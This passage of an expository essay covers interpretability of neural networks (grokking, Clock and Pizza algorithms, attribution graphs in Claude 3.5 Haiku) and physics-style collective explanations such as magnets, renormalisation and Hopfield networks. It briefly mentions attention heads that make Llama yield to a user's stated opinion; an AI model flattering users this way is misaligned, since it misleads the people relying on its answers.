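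The mechanism also explained a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at each stage of training and measured the effect on the training pairs. From about pass 1,400, deleting them did increasing harm, although the intact network's results barely changed. The network was gradually relying more on the circuit and less on memorised answers. The jump came when a training rule that penalises large weights removed what remained of the memorised answers. Test scores alone would have shown no progress for thousands of passes. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and understanding a network with only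 one task took them a great deal of manual work.

### One task and several algorithms

If different networks learned unrelated ways of doing the same sum, every new network would need a fresh investigation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) seemed to find such unrelated methods in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds angles, as described above. The Pizza algorithm works from the point halfway between the two points on the circle.

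On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, half-way from the centre to the rim. The point halfway between 1 and 1 is simply 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line, much as someone might identify a slice of pizza. In general, the score for a candidate c becomes

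|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are opposite each other, this distance is zero. The pairs 10 and 4, which add up to 2, and 11 and 5, which add up to 4, both have their midpoint exactly at the centre, so the network cannot tell them apart on this circle. It needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

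Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with fixed attention. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they reduced this network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The fixed-attention network got 33% of pairs right with one circle and 91% with three, whereas the network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every pair right.

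McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, several leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The primes 113 and 59 can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, but each frequency still sorts the possible answers into rough groups. For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. The frequency 14 barely distinguishes 7 from 15 and 112, and the frequency 35 barely distinguishes it from 49 and 78, but only 7 is in both groups.

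On this account, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so each tenfold increase in the modulus should add the same number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in networks of several designs. In networks that add modulo 66, which does have smaller factors, they also found a preference for frequencies that match those factors.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found evidence that the two algorithms are even more alike. They took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the input to each group as a whole. In both the Clock network and the Pizza network, these inputs formed the same flat disc of summed points, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock circuit,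 which computes the angle of the sum before the neurons act, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

If they are right, the network's neurons, not its attention heads, create the products in the trigonometric identities. A neuron that receives cos(wa) + cos(wb) can do this because its response is nonlinear. Squaring the sum, for example, gives a term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), and turning negative sums into zero has a partly similar effect. The deletions by Nanda and colleagues are compatible with this revision, because they confirmed which frequencies the network uses and how it computes its final scores, but not where the multiplication happens.

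Whether the networks have one algorithm or two depends on what someone wants to explain. Explaining which pairs a particular network has trouble with requires the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured, but the common scheme better explains how networks manage to add at all. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The episode is encouraging for the mechanist's case because measurement can narrow such disputes, though researchers spent years revising their account of a network with only a few hundred neurons and one task.

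Two recent studies extend the account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that receives and produces numbers as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier researchers had found a mixture of all frequencies because of the mathematical tool they chose. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. A mechanism can therefore look unreadable because researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

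### From Dallas to Austin

A commercial language model has far more parts than these networks, and researchers have no textbook formula to guide their search. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have found Texas first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

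Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls the result a replacement model. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

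The researchers next draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The program runs the prompt and records which features are active. It adds an error term wherever the replacement model's activations differ from the original's, to make up the difference. It also copies the original model's attention patterns, which are how much each attention head weights each token. Holding these fixed, it calculates how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output, and it removes the weak connections. The researchers then group related features by hand.

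In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, so the model uses the two-step path and the shortcut in parallel.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it name things that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, a form of patching, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on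 the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

The method can also reveal steps that are hard to infer from a finished text. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

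The researchers who developed the method estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is subjective, but it shows how far the method is from routinely producing results like the Dallas one. The researchers also warn that failing to find dangerous reasoning in a model would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, since the method could easily have missed it.

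By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, the Dallas explanation is incomplete. Its features belong to a stand-in for the model, so only the interventions connect them to anything in Claude. The error terms are gaps in the causal chain, and so is the copied attention, because the graph doesn't explain why a head carried information about Dallas to the end of the sentence. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last gap by using features to explain where the heads attend and adding this to the graphs. The explanation of the modular addition network comes much closer to meeting the criteria, but that network was small enough for researchers to examine every neuron.

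### Every mechanism is a mechanism for something

In each case, the researchers began with a behaviour and used the network's outputs to test their account of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that contrasting mechanism with behaviour is misleading. Philosophers define a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces, so which parts belong to it depends on the phenomenon. The heads that make Llama yield to a stated opinion count as one mechanism only because they produce that behaviour. A bare "Are you sure?" involves a largely different set of heads.

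Behaviour can also be evidence of which mechanism a network uses. Williams and colleagues recommend testing for the errors characteristic of a particular algorithm, as well as scoring whether a model succeeds. In one of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied, the score of the right answer varied with the distance between the two inputs, a clue observable from inputs and outputs alone. Two networks with identical accuracy can therefore differ in their finer behaviour, and the difference can show researchers where to look for the mechanism.

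Unlike Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure, Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists describe mechanisms in cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. Williams and colleagues think the choice of division should depend on whether someone wants to control a model, detect deception or understand how the model generalises. Modular addition supports their view, since the formula for each network and the scheme common to all the networks are both accurate answers to different questions.

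Their argument shows that the two kinds of research aren't rivals, but the two kinds of explanation still aren't equivalent. A list of the prompts that produce "Austin" would not have let anyone predict that adding California features to the Dallas prompt yields "Sacramento". Researchers can use the two together on a case like the spatial question that most models failed. Once behavioural tests have found the detail that matters, the versions of the question with and without it would make a good pair for patching, which anyone with access to a model's weights could use to find where the processing first goes wrong.

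## How collective concepts explain in physics

Patching can explain a network's answer because changing one head can change the answer. In a gas, changing one molecule has no effect that a gauge could detect, and physicists explain the gas's behaviour using quantities that describe all its molecules together. People have long disputed whether such quantities explain anything that the parts don't. Much of the dispute is about physics, where physicists know the laws that govern the parts and can often work out what follows from them.

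### Pressure and temperature

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Suppose a sealed jar of air sits in a fire until its lid flies off, and someone knows the position and velocity of every molecule just before. With enough computing power, they could calculate every collision with the lid and show that it had to come off. But the calculation wouldn't show whether the lid would still have come off if the molecules had been in different positions, or how hot the jar had to be.

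Pressure and temperature answer both questions. In a box of length L, a molecule of mass M that moves back and forth at speed v hits the same wall every 2L/v seconds. Each hit gives the wall a momentum of 2Mv, so the average force is Mv²/L. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure P of N/V times the average of Mv², where V is the volume. At temperature T that average is kT, where k is a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. So

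PV = NkT.

If someone sealed the jar at 300 kelvin (27°C) and the lid gives way at one and a half times the original pressure, the lid comes off at 450 kelvin. The positions of the molecules don't matter, because there are so many that the random differences between their collisions average out to around one part in a hundred billion.

If every molecule happened to be moving parallel to the lid, the pressure on the lid would be zero. The laws of motion allow such exceptions, so the derivation also needs the premise that the gas is not in one of these extremely rare arrangements.

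*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the use of collective concepts in physics as coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. A simulation of molecules has to track each one's position and momentum, while fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once we know the bulk quantities, further facts about individual molecules don't improve our predictions of the fluid's behaviour.

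### A magnet

A magnet shows more clearly how the detail drops out. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet, called a spin. In the simplest model, a spin points either up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they don't. They therefore tend to line up, while heat tends to scramble them. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins. It is 1 if they all point up and 0 if half point up and half point down.

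Calculating m exactly is hard, because each spin depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. The mean-field approximation gets around this by pretending that every neighbour has the average value m. A spin with z neighbours then has energy −zJm if it points up and +zJm if it points down. Statistical physics makes the probability of a state proportional to e^(−energy/kT), so with x = zJm/kT the spin's average value is

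(e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) = tanh x.

But this spin is like any other, so its average has to be m as well. Writing Tc for zJ/k gives

m = tanh(m Tc/T).

The equation always has the solution m = 0. For any positive x, tanh x is smaller than x. If T is at or above Tc, then for any positive m, tanh(m Tc/T) is smaller than m Tc/T, which is no larger than m, so no positive m can satisfy the equation. By symmetry no negative m can either, so the magnetisation is exactly zero.

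Below Tc this changes. At half of Tc the equation becomes m = tanh(2m). Suppose the spins lean slightly upwards, with m = 0.10. Each spin then responds with an average of tanh 0.20, or about 0.20, which makes its neighbours respond more strongly. Repeating the calculation gives 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, where m settles with about 98% of the spins pointing up. A slight lean downwards leads to −0.96 instead. At 0.9 of Tc the magnetisation settles at 0.53, and at 0.99 of Tc at 0.17.

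Most of the microscopic details no longer matter. The coupling strength and the number of neighbours matter only through their effect on Tc, so magnets with four and six neighbours per spin follow the same curve when temperature is measured in units of Tc. It also doesn't matter which 2% of the spins point down.

The approximation arguably assumes this result, since it replaces the neighbours with their average at the start. The replacement is exact only if every spin interacts equally, and very weakly, with all the others. On a cubic grid, where each spin has six neighbours, the approximation gives Tc = 6J/k instead of the true value of about 4.5J/k. On a flat square grid it gives 4J/k instead of 2.27J/k. For a single chain of spins it gives 2J/k, but a real chain never magnetises above absolute zero. An average can therefore be the right quantity to study even when a theory that keeps only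 the average gets its value wrong.

### Why different substances behave alike

Physicists call m an order parameter, a collective number that shows which large-scale state a system is in. It is zero in the disordered state and nonzero in the ordered one. For water, the order parameter is the difference in density between liquid and vapour. This difference shrinks as the two are heated together under pressure and vanishes at 374°C, above which they are no longer distinct.

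Just below the transition, order parameters shrink in proportion to (1 − T/Tc)^β for some exponent β. The mean-field equation gives β = 1/2, so if the temperature moves eight times closer to Tc, m should fall to about 35% of its earlier value. In a three-dimensional model with interactions between neighbours only, β is about 0.326, and m falls to about half. Experimenters find values close to 0.326 in magnets whose spins favour a single axis and also in fluids near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, even though fluids have no spins and their molecules move freely.

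This agreement is called universality. Rice, in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic. The exponent depends on a few general properties, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and not on what the system is made of.

The explanation comes from renormalisation, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. A physicist takes a model, averages over its smallest details, works out how the remaining pieces affect one another, and repeats the procedure on the result.

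For the chain of spins, let t be tanh(J/kT), which is also the average product of two neighbouring spins. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. For spins two places apart, the average product is t², so removing every second spin leaves another chain with t² in place of t. Repeating this from t = 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. Spins far enough apart are therefore unrelated, which is why the chain never magnetises. A chain that starts at 0.5 also approaches 0, so the starting value doesn't affect the behaviour at large scales.

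On a square or cubic grid, where the couplings end up depends on the temperature. Above Tc they fade as they do in the chain, and below it they grow until all the spins line up. Exactly at Tc they settle at values that further steps don't change, called a fixed point. Models that differ in many microscopic details approach the same fixed point, because most of their differences shrink at each step. A few differences grow, including the distance of the temperature from Tc, and how fast they grow near the fixed point determines β. A magnet and a fluid with the same fixed point therefore have the same β.

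### Reducing without rebuilding

Three claims about collective concepts are easily confused. The weakest is that they are convenient because they save work. A stronger claim is that they are indispensable, because without them some questions have no answer, however much one knows about the parts. The strongest is that the collective behaviour cannot be derived from the laws of the parts at all. Nobody disputes that temperature is convenient, and the derivations above are evidence against the strongest claim, at least for gases and simple magnets. Most of the argument should therefore be about indispensability, but in practice writers shift between that claim and the strongest one.

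In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) fully accepted that ordinary matter obeys known basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the rest of nature. He argued that new kinds of behaviour appear as systems grow, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws themselves.

Anderson's main example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Chemists treat it as lopsided, with negative charge towards the nitrogen. Yet quantum mechanics implies that no unchanging state of the molecule can be lopsided in this way. The nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second, and the only unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverted twin. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has measured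 any inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but for sugar it would be pointless to use the symmetrical state, and chemists take the molecule's shape as given.

Physicists call this broken symmetry. The laws treat two states alike, but the system is in only one of them. The magnet also breaks symmetry when it settles at 0.96 rather than −0.96.

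Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without first imagining the pyramid, a shape that no unchanging state of the molecule has. He also pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, for 30 years before they did so. Both examples support the claim that collective concepts are indispensable, though mainly for discovery. The 1957 explanation of superconductivity was a theory of interacting electrons, so the delay hardly suggests that the behaviour can't be derived.

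Laughlin and Pines (2000) point out in *The Theory of Everything* that the equation of ordinary quantum mechanics covers air, rocks and people, but nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. If describing one particle takes 100 numbers, describing ten takes 100¹⁰, and they hold that no computer will ever get past this limit. Approximations work for many things, including the sizes of atoms and the lengths of chemical bonds, but tend to fail where there are no experiments to guide them.

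Their most interesting argument starts from measurements on superconducting rings, which give the magnetic flux quantum to high accuracy even though the rings are large and imperfect. Laughlin and Pines reason that approximate calculations can't predict exact results, so the measurement can't be deduced from the equation. A "higher organizing principle", in this case broken symmetry, makes the result exact, and the result would stay exact even if the microscopic laws were different.

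The last point seems right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Solving an equation in full is only one way of deriving something from it. The proof that m is exactly zero above Tc in the mean-field magnet used an inequality and didn't list any arrangements of spins. General symmetry arguments work the same way. If a result would still hold under different laws, that shows only that it follows from many sets of laws, which may include ours. The memory barrier is also weaker than it looks, because a quantum computer could in principle store the state of many particles without a separate number for each possibility.

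In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergent behaviour as novel and robust, and reduction as a form of logical deduction. In each of his examples, he lets a number N, usually the number of components in a system, go to infinity. He can then deduce the new behaviour, but he can't deduce its strong form if N stays finite.

In any finite magnet above absolute zero, the spins will eventually all turn over by chance, so over a long enough time the magnetisation m averages zero even below Tc. Only an infinite magnet has a perfectly sharp transition. But in a magnet large enough to hold, the spins would take far longer than the age of the universe to turn over, so the infinite model is an excellent guide. Part of the dispute over derivation is therefore about whether the theory of the parts includes the infinite limit. If it does,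 the sharp transition follows from the theory, whereas a theory restricted to finite N gives a transition that is only very nearly sharp.

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) notes that all of Butterfield's physical examples involve limits. In a 2018 paper on phonons, the units of vibration in a crystal, Alexander Franklin and Eleanor Knox gave an example that supports his conclusion without involving a limit.

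A simple example is two equal weights in a row between two walls, joined to each other and to the walls by three identical springs. If x and y are the weights' displacements, then in suitable units the first weight's acceleration is y − 2x and the second's is x − 2y, so neither equation can be solved alone. Adding the equations shows that x + y has acceleration −(x + y), which means it follows a simple oscillation of its own. Subtracting them shows that x − y also oscillates independently, √3 times as fast. These two oscillations describe the motion completely, because x and y can be recovered from their sum and difference.

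A crystal of N atoms has about 3N such patterns of vibration, each spread over the whole crystal. In quantum mechanics the energy of each pattern changes in fixed steps, and a phonon is one step. When the forces between atoms aren't perfectly springlike, phonons collide and decay much as particles do, and physicists use this to explain how an insulating crystal conducts heat. Franklin and Knox argue that phonons count as emergent because the change of variables makes new explanations available. Phonons are a good example of a collective concept that is hard to do without even though it can be derived step by step. Tracking each atom would give the same motions, but it would be very hard to recognise in them the phonon collisions that slow the heat.

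### One behaviour, many arrangements

Philosophers have mostly defended collective explanations by appealing to multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam, in *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), asked why a cubical peg, fifteen sixteenths of an inch wide, passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. One could describe the peg as a lattice of atoms, calculate every path it might take, and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a terrible one. The good explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg, which measures 1.33 inches from corner to corner, is too big for the round hole. This explanation works for any rigid material, whereas the calculation applies only to this particular arrangement of atoms.

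In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) replied that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be wrong to say that the peg failed to go through because it is green, since colour has no effect on the outcome, but the atoms do have an effect. Generality and detail are both virtues, and Sober held that choosing between them is a matter of taste. He granted that unified theories often predict better, which is a reason to believe them, but in Putnam's example we already accept both accounts as true.

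Putnam also argued that the atomic derivation relies on accidental premises, such as where each atom happens to be, and that the laws of economics can't follow from physics for the same reason. Andrew Lugg showed in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974) that this argument would also rule out reducing gas pressure to molecular motion, because deducing the pressure from the laws of motion requires equally accidental facts about the container. If pressure still counts as reduced, the need for such facts doesn't prevent reduction elsewhere.

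Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, applied multiple realisability to laws. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would be a long list joined by "or". Reducing Gresham's law to physics in the strict sense would require a scientific law that matches "payment" to a single physical kind, and Fodor saw no chance of finding one. So physics can be true of everything without making economics redundant.

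Sober didn't mind that the physical account joins many different cases with "or". If physics shows that each way of paying leads to the outcome that Gresham's law predicts, then the law follows case by case, and he thought nothing mysterious remained. Even the law that water boils above 100°C is a kind of list, since it covers 101°, 102° and so on.

That derivation shows that the law is true, but not why such different cases agree. If each case has its own unrelated proof, the agreement looks like a coincidence. For magnets and fluids, renormalisation explains the agreement by showing that their differences shrink away. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, base an account of explanation on this. One of their examples is a model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid looks like that, yet the model gets the large-scale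 flow right. They hold that the model explains real flow because of the demonstration that the details distinguishing it from real fluids are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with them.

Marc Lange objected in 2015 that Batterman and Rice's account threatens to collapse into the one they reject. The model and the fluid have features in common, including the conservation of momentum in collisions, and the demonstration would fail without them. This objection seems correct, but it weakens their account less than it might appear, because someone still has to show that the few common features are enough, and a complete molecular description of one fluid doesn't show that.

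Indispensability has its best support here. The question of why these two substances have the same exponent is about both of them, and about others that might have existed. A calculator of unlimited power could simulate each substance separately and output 0.326 both times. To answer the question, it would also have to identify what the substances have in common, using an order parameter or something equivalent. Fodor's own example, from economics, is less secure than the magnet because economics has no renormalisation theory.

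### Whether the parts do all the causal work

Jaegwon Kim raised a different difficulty in a series of works from the late 1980s onwards. When a magnet makes a compass needle swing, its magnetisation depends entirely on its spins, since it can't change unless some of them do. The exact arrangement of spins is also sufficient to make the needle swing. Events don't normally have two separate sufficient causes, though a death might if two bullets hit a man at the same moment. So the arrangement causes the swing, and the magnetisation doesn't, unless it is simply the arrangement under another name.

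Kim mainly had the mind in view, and argued that beliefs and desires face this problem if they are distinct from states of the brain. Fodor suspected that the argument would apply far beyond the mind. In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) recounts that Fodor asked Kim the title's question in reply. Kim did not accept the implication. He held that a large object can have causal powers that none of its parts has. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can hold down a rug that no single molecule could. In his argument, therefore, the competition is between two descriptions of the whole magnet, one that gives every spin and one that gives only the average, and not between the magnet and its atoms.

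Stephen Yablo answered in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what the effect required and leave out the rest. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was sufficient, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the better answer is that it pecked because the triangle was red. Likewise, any other arrangement of spins with m = 0.96 would have moved the needle in the same way, while an arrangement with m = 0 would not have moved it.

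On Woodward's account, a cause is something whose change would change the effect, so this can be tested. One can vary the arrangement of the spins while keeping m fixed, then vary m, and see whether the needle's movement changes in each case. If it changes only when m does, m captures everything about the spins that the needle depends on. Erik Hoel's "effective information" is one attempt to quantify this. The arrangement is still a cause, but it doesn't compete with m as a separate cause would, because m is a less detailed description of the arrangement.

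The same test gives a reason to doubt Sober's view that the choice of detail is a matter of taste. For the peg, it is enough to change the atoms while the dimensions stay the same, and then to change the dimensions, letting the atoms change with them. Sober had considered a test of this kind and found it useless because it seemed to require changing the peg's dimensions while every atom stayed the same, which is impossible, but the test doesn't require that.

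Sober's own example of smoking shows that the details can matter. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two harmful ingredients, that one gives smokers a 20% risk of lung cancer and the other 5%, and that half of smokers inhale each. The average risk for smokers is then 12.5%, but neither group has that risk. Even among people who all smoke, the ingredient makes a difference, and a doctor would want to know which one a patient inhaled. So the right level of description depends on the effect in question, and it takes an experiment or a proof to find out whether the details matter to that effect. In the case of the magnet, a compass needle responds to the average of the spins, but a microscope tip held over a single atom responds mainly to that atom, and m = 0.96 gives only a 98% chance that the atom's spin points up.

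## The case for collective concepts in neural networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should explain AI models by their large-scale properties, as physicists do with magnets. They regard these models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and produce properties that a few components alone would not have. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability research should likewise start from a model's higher-level characteristics rather than its neurons and circuits.

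Supporters of collective concepts point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. This holds for some behaviours more than others. Chen and colleagues, for example, removed most of a model's tendency to yield to stated opinions by deleting a small set of attention heads. The comparison with the weather also leaves open whether networks have suitable collective quantities. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and their differences average out, but training gives every neuron its own weights. Researchers therefore have to find a collective quantity for networks and show that it works. Some are looking for laws of learning that hold across many networks, and others for collective states within a single trained model.

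### The Hopfield network

Physicists already have such a quantity for a network that John Hopfield described in 1982, in work that later earned him a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Each of its N neurons is either firing (+1) or silent (−1). A memory is a list of such values, one for each neuron. Hopfield stored memories by choosing the weights with a formula instead of training them. If ξᵢ is neuron i's value in a memory, the weight between neurons i and j is

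Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all the memories).

The weight is positive if the two neurons have the same value in most of the memories, and negative if they usually differ. To recall a memory, the network starts from a damaged version of it. The neurons then update one at a time. Each neuron adds up the other neurons' values, each multiplied by the weight connecting the two, and takes the value +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

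The overlap, m = (1/N) × (the sum of ξᵢxᵢ), measures how well recall is going, where xᵢ is neuron i's current value. It is 1 if the network's state matches the memory exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated. If 80 neurons out of 100 match, m is (80 − 20)/100, or 0.6. As Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, show, putting the formula for the weights into the update rule gives

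new xᵢ = the sign of (ξᵢ¹m₁ + ξᵢ²m₂ + …),

with one term for each memory. The rest of the network affects neuron i only through the overlaps. With a single memory and an overlap of 0.6, the total for every neuron is 0.6 times its correct value. Each neuron therefore takes its correct value when it updates, whichever 20 were wrong. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, points out that a network with one memory is equivalent to the mean-field magnet. If "up" means the value that a neuron has in the memory, then m is the magnetisation.

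The network also has an energy that never rises when a neuron updates. It equals −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps. In 1986 Hopfield and David Tank compared this energy to the entropy of a gas. No neuron responds to the energy, but it explains where the network comes to rest.

More memories make recall harder. Suppose the network is in the state of its first memory. The total for each neuron is then its correct value, of size 1, plus interference from the other memories. If the memories are random, the interference adds up like the steps of a random walk, and its typical size for P memories in N neurons is √(P/N). With 100 memories in 1,000 neurons, this is 0.32. A neuron flips only if the interference opposes its correct value and is more than three times the typical size, which happens to fewer than one neuron in a thousand. But each flipped neuron lowers the overlap with the first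 memory and makes further flips more likely.

Hopfield estimated that recall would work up to about 0.15 memories per neuron. *A walk in the statistical mechanical formulation of neural networks* (2014) gives the limit as about 0.14 when updates contain no randomness. Below the limit the overlap stays close to 1, although *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) notes that interference from the other memories always keeps recall slightly imperfect. Above the limit the overlap drops abruptly to near 0, whereas a magnet's magnetisation shrinks gradually as the temperature approaches Tc. A network of 1,000 neurons can hold 130 random memories well, but if it stores 160 it loses nearly all of them, not just the 20 over the limit.

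The overloaded network fails because it holds too many memories for its size. No neuron or weight is faulty, so a researcher who studied only single neurons would have trouble finding the cause.

The network can also settle in states that are not memories. Suppose each neuron takes the value it has in at least two of three memories. The overlap with each memory is then 0.5, so the total for a neuron is half the sum of its three values. That total has the same sign as the majority value, so the network stays in this state. The limit of 0.14 is specific to one design. In newer versions, which use a rule related to attention in language models, capacity grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

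### Laws of learning

Modern networks get their weights from training, not from a formula, so a theory of them has to cover training too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes calling it learning mechanics. The theory would predict averages over many weights and examples, and would describe typical behaviour rather than give worst-case guarantees. The paper's evidence includes simple networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which the number of neurons goes to infinity, and empirical regularities such as the scaling laws for prediction error.

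One regularity concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For a single weight w with loss sw²/2, the sharpness is s. Each training step subtracts the slope, sw, multiplied by the learning rate η, so the new weight is (1 − ηs)w. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w moves closer to the minimum at zero. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and w moves further away. The boundary between the two cases is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

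In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier and found that the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there. One might have expected a large network to stay well below this boundary or to blow up. Theorists have since explained that the sharpness stops rising because the swings push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less. They can't yet explain why it rises, except in very simple networks. The regularity holds when every training step uses all the data, but developers usually compute each step from a small random batch.

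Simon and colleagues also report behaviour that resembles universality in physics. Image generators of quite different designs produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. Networks with different designs and data also seem to develop similar internal representations, although a 2026 study found that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Researchers can already use the theory to choose a learning rate on a small network and keep it for a much larger one. But nobody can yet calculate the exponents in the scaling laws from the data and the network's design. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks.

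Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, asked when a few collective numbers can replace all the weights exactly. Suppose a network multiplies two weights, a and w, to produce its output, and the right output is 2. Weights of 1 and 1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 2 and ½. But when training starts, the first network's output rises at a rate of 2 and the second's at a rate of 4.25, because the rate is proportional to a² + w². The output alone is therefore not enough to predict how it will change. The output and a² + w² together are enough, but that is still two numbers, as many as there are weights.

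Wang and colleagues then found a case in which the replacement needs far fewer numbers. They trained a network with 240 neurons and 720 adjustable numbers on three inputs. Neurons that respond to the same inputs form a group, and each group needs only five averages, such as the average product of a neuron's input and output weights. With three groups, the resulting 15 numbers reproduced the network's outputs throughout training with errors of about 10⁻¹³.

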